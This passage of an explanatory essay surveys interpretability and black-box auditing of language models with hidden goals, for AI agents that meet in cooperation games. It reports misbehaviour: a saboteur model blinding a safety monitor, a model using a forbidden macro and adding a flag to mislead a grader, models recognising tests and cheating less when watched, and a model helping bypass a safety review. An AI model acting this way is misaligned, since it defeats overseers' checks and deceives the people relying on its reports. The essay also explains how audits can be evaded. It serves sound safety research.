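A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Training rewards accurate sums and penalises using many features, so the autoencoder learns to use the third. Somebody then has to work out what that feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

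A sparse autoencoder can't reveal a concept that it has no feature for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on ordinary text and applied it to the model with the hidden goal. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models, and it didn't reliably help the automated auditors.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a better result. The researchers gave two models three hidden objectives each, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They found features that were 5 to 22 times more active when a model was pursuing an objective, and suppressing those features removed the behaviour completely. But the researchers already knew which prompts would trigger the objectives, whereas an auditor would first have to find such prompts.

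Researchers train a probe to answer one yes-or-no question that they choose in advance. They collect activations for which they know the answer and fit a weighted sum of them that separates "yes" from "no". *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which a probe of this kind could predict whether a model's answer was correct, while the model's stated confidence was almost no help in predicting this. If every training example of defection came from a long negotiation, however, a probe might learn to detect long negotiations instead. To train a probe for defection, a player would also need examples of the opponent's own network defecting.

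Other methods use a language model as the translator. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports that when one set of these oracles was tested on safety tasks, about half of their free-text answers were too generic to check.

In a natural language autoencoder, which needs no questions, one copy of the model turns an activation into a text description, and a second copy turns the description back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original activation, so the description has to carry information about it. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

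Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions reflect what drives a model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, ending in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words, converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended its line with "mouse" or "house". The descriptions also contain invented details, such as a quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text, so the researchers trust broad themes and claims that recur over several tokens more.

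Automated auditors using this tool found the hidden goal 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The earlier 13% came from a different agent that could search the data, so the figures aren't comparable. The choice of layer mattered a lot, since explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's individual preferences but never the motive behind them.

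Anthropic has also used the method to check models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which only the questions had been translated into English. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to True. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. In both cases, the method helped explain behaviour that was already visible in a transcript.

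### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as a hidden preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

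The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It won if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that chooses the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
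| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A version of the model with its activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need access to the model's activations. With one of them, the agent had the model write the user's messages, which exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The users this model invented claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had been full of such people. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two versions of the model.

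Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models trained not to confess by the stronger method. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that noisy tools can distract an agent from better approaches. The model pushed towards honesty, for instance, often admitted to faults it didn't have.

The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Agents found the behaviour in only 22.2% of these cases on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, so a stronger one would probably do better. But behaviours that researchers implant with brief training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. A dishonest author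 could also choose whichever training method makes the agent hardest to audit.

### A saboteur that doesn't hide

Audits work much better when the model doesn't try to conceal itself. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, changed the monitor's functions to return empty lists so that it could no longer detect anything. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each audit. One researcher then had two hours to pick out the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

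The agent's report exposed only one of the three. Its files contained transcripts with evidence against the other two, but averages over thousands of conversations hid them. If a model commits sabotage in 0.5% of 2,100 transcripts, only about ten contain it, which is too few to change the average noticeably. A person who reads the most suspicious transcripts can still find an instance of sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a saboteur that recognised the tests might have behaved well throughout.

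### Models that recognise a test

Some models already show signs of recognising tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for these signs in Claude Opus 4.6 using natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in text. In one test, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In a transcript where it declined and never mentioned a test, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic reports that descriptions referred to testing in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These figures help compare situations, but they don't measure how strongly the model "believes" anything.

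A model's ability to recognise a test matters most if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a quick experiment on a task that invites cheating. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and covers one task. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

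The UK AI Security Institute has found a broader decline in how well people can oversee such models. Based on its tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

A calculation shows how much this can weaken the evidence from a clean test record. Suppose one agent in 20 is a hidden defector that would defect in a fifth of real deals, honest agents never defect, and an agent passes 20 tests in a row.

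| Share of tests the defector recognises | Chance that it passes all 20 | Chance that an agent with a clean record is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 67% | 3.4% |

In the second row, the tests hardly change the original estimate of 5%. Simulating an opponent outside a program game has the same weakness, as in the example of Alice and Bobble's AI.

### From a tendency to a move

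A completely successful audit establishes what a model tends to do, but a player needs to know what it will do in one particular match, and small changes of wording can alter that. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. Asked to explain a program, Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

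They collected thousands of such cases and used them to test three of the methods described above. A predictor agent saw a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would greatly alter how often some behaviour appeared. Some predictors could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of these predictors did better than one that saw only the transcript. The result held for predictors from three companies, and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better settings didn't change it.

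The tools affected individual predictions, but the helpful and misleading cases cancelled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among cases where the change mattered, descriptions from natural language autoencoders explicitly presented one as causing the other only 0.6% of the time. For example, a description might mention the opponent's late delivery and defection without indicating whether the model would have defected after an on-time delivery.

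Karvonen and colleagues improved predictions by training models to predict their own behaviour. A player couldn't rely on such predictions from another company's agent, because that company could train the agent to give false ones.

Anyone who has the model can skip the explanations and run it with the changed prompt, as the researchers did to get their answers. The tools matter when nobody can run the model on the real input, which is usually the case when the model is an opponent.

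### What an opponent can see

Two agents that meet over the internet rarely have each other's weights, so they usually cannot use sparse autoencoders, probes or description models. Even the most successful text-based tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' test need access that an ordinary chat interface may not allow, such as the ability to choose the first words of the model's answer. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an AI agent that monitors another typically reviews the other's actions and written reasoning, but an opponent normally sees only the messages that the other agent chooses to send.

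Agents also have little time to audit each other. Treutlein and colleagues' researcher needed two hours and a prepared set of transcripts, while two purchasing agents may settle a deal in seconds. An independent auditor could do the work once and publish the result. A two-hour audit used in a million deals would take about 7 milliseconds of the auditor's time per deal.

A published audit helps only if the other company runs the model that the auditor examined, under similar instructions. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review, and the investigators traced this to a line in its instructions that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A reader would not expect that line to have this effect. An audit of the same weights under other instructions could have missed the behavior.

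### Cooperating without understanding

People cooperate all the time with others whose minds they can't read. A shopkeeper doesn't need to know a supplier's motives if the supplier has delivered on time for years. On this view, agents can cooperate without solving the problem of opacity, because they can rely on each other's tendencies and track records.

An agent's track record is useful evidence. If an agent has completed 1,000 deals without defecting, and the next deal is like the others, one can be 95% confident that the chance of defection is below about 0.3%. A public record also gives the agent a reason to keep behaving well. With the payoffs used here, an agent gains 2 extra points by defecting against a cooperator. It then loses 2 points in each later deal with a partner who has seen the record and defects in response, because it gets 1 point instead of 3. One such deal cancels the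 gain, and a second makes defecting a loss. Repeated games work the same way, and they sharply raised cooperation among the language models in the CoopEval experiments.

The argument is weaker for an agent whose author is planning one large theft. If defecting in a single big deal earned 95 extra points, it would take 48 later deals to cancel the gain. The author would sacrifice little by first making a thousand honest small deals to earn the necessary trust. The record also has to stay attached to its owner, and a company can restart its agent under a new name in minutes, while a dishonest supplier has trouble changing identity. Records therefore work best when deals are of similar size and identities are hard to change. Where those conditions fail, people rely on contracts, courts and credit limits, and agents could do the same.

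Statistical evidence can also support cooperation in a single meeting, if it concerns how alike the two agents are. Someone facing an exact copy of themselves might reason that both will make the same choice, so cooperating would earn 3 points and defecting 1. Evidential decision theory accepts this reasoning because one's own choice is evidence about the other's. Causal decision theory rejects it and recommends defecting, because one's choice doesn't cause the other's.

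Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it couldn't affect the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, chose more or less at random. Each model made only ten decisions at each score, so the percentages are rough.

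They also propose a theory of when such cooperation is stable. Suppose that if one agent changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise carries on as before. Starting from mutual cooperation, an agent that begins to defect with probability q then earns, with the payoffs used here,

3 + (2 − 3b)q − bq²

points on average. This is never above 3 if b is at least 2/3, so neither agent gains by changing. At b = 0, which means the agents choose independently, defecting all the time earns 5, as in the ordinary game. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) contains a related proof that agents who see only a single number for their similarity can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents who can read each other's source code.

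All of this depends on the similarity score being accurate and relevant. Kundu and colleagues found that the benchmark used to compute the score made little difference to how much the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini 3 Flash and two other models cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. A defector could exploit such a model just by claiming to be similar to it.

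A benchmark score can also mislead when the agent isn't gaming the test, because two agents may agree on nearly every question and differ in the one decision that matters. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted hidden behaviours with as few as 6,000 training conversations, half of them ordinary ones included to keep the rest of the model's behaviour normal.
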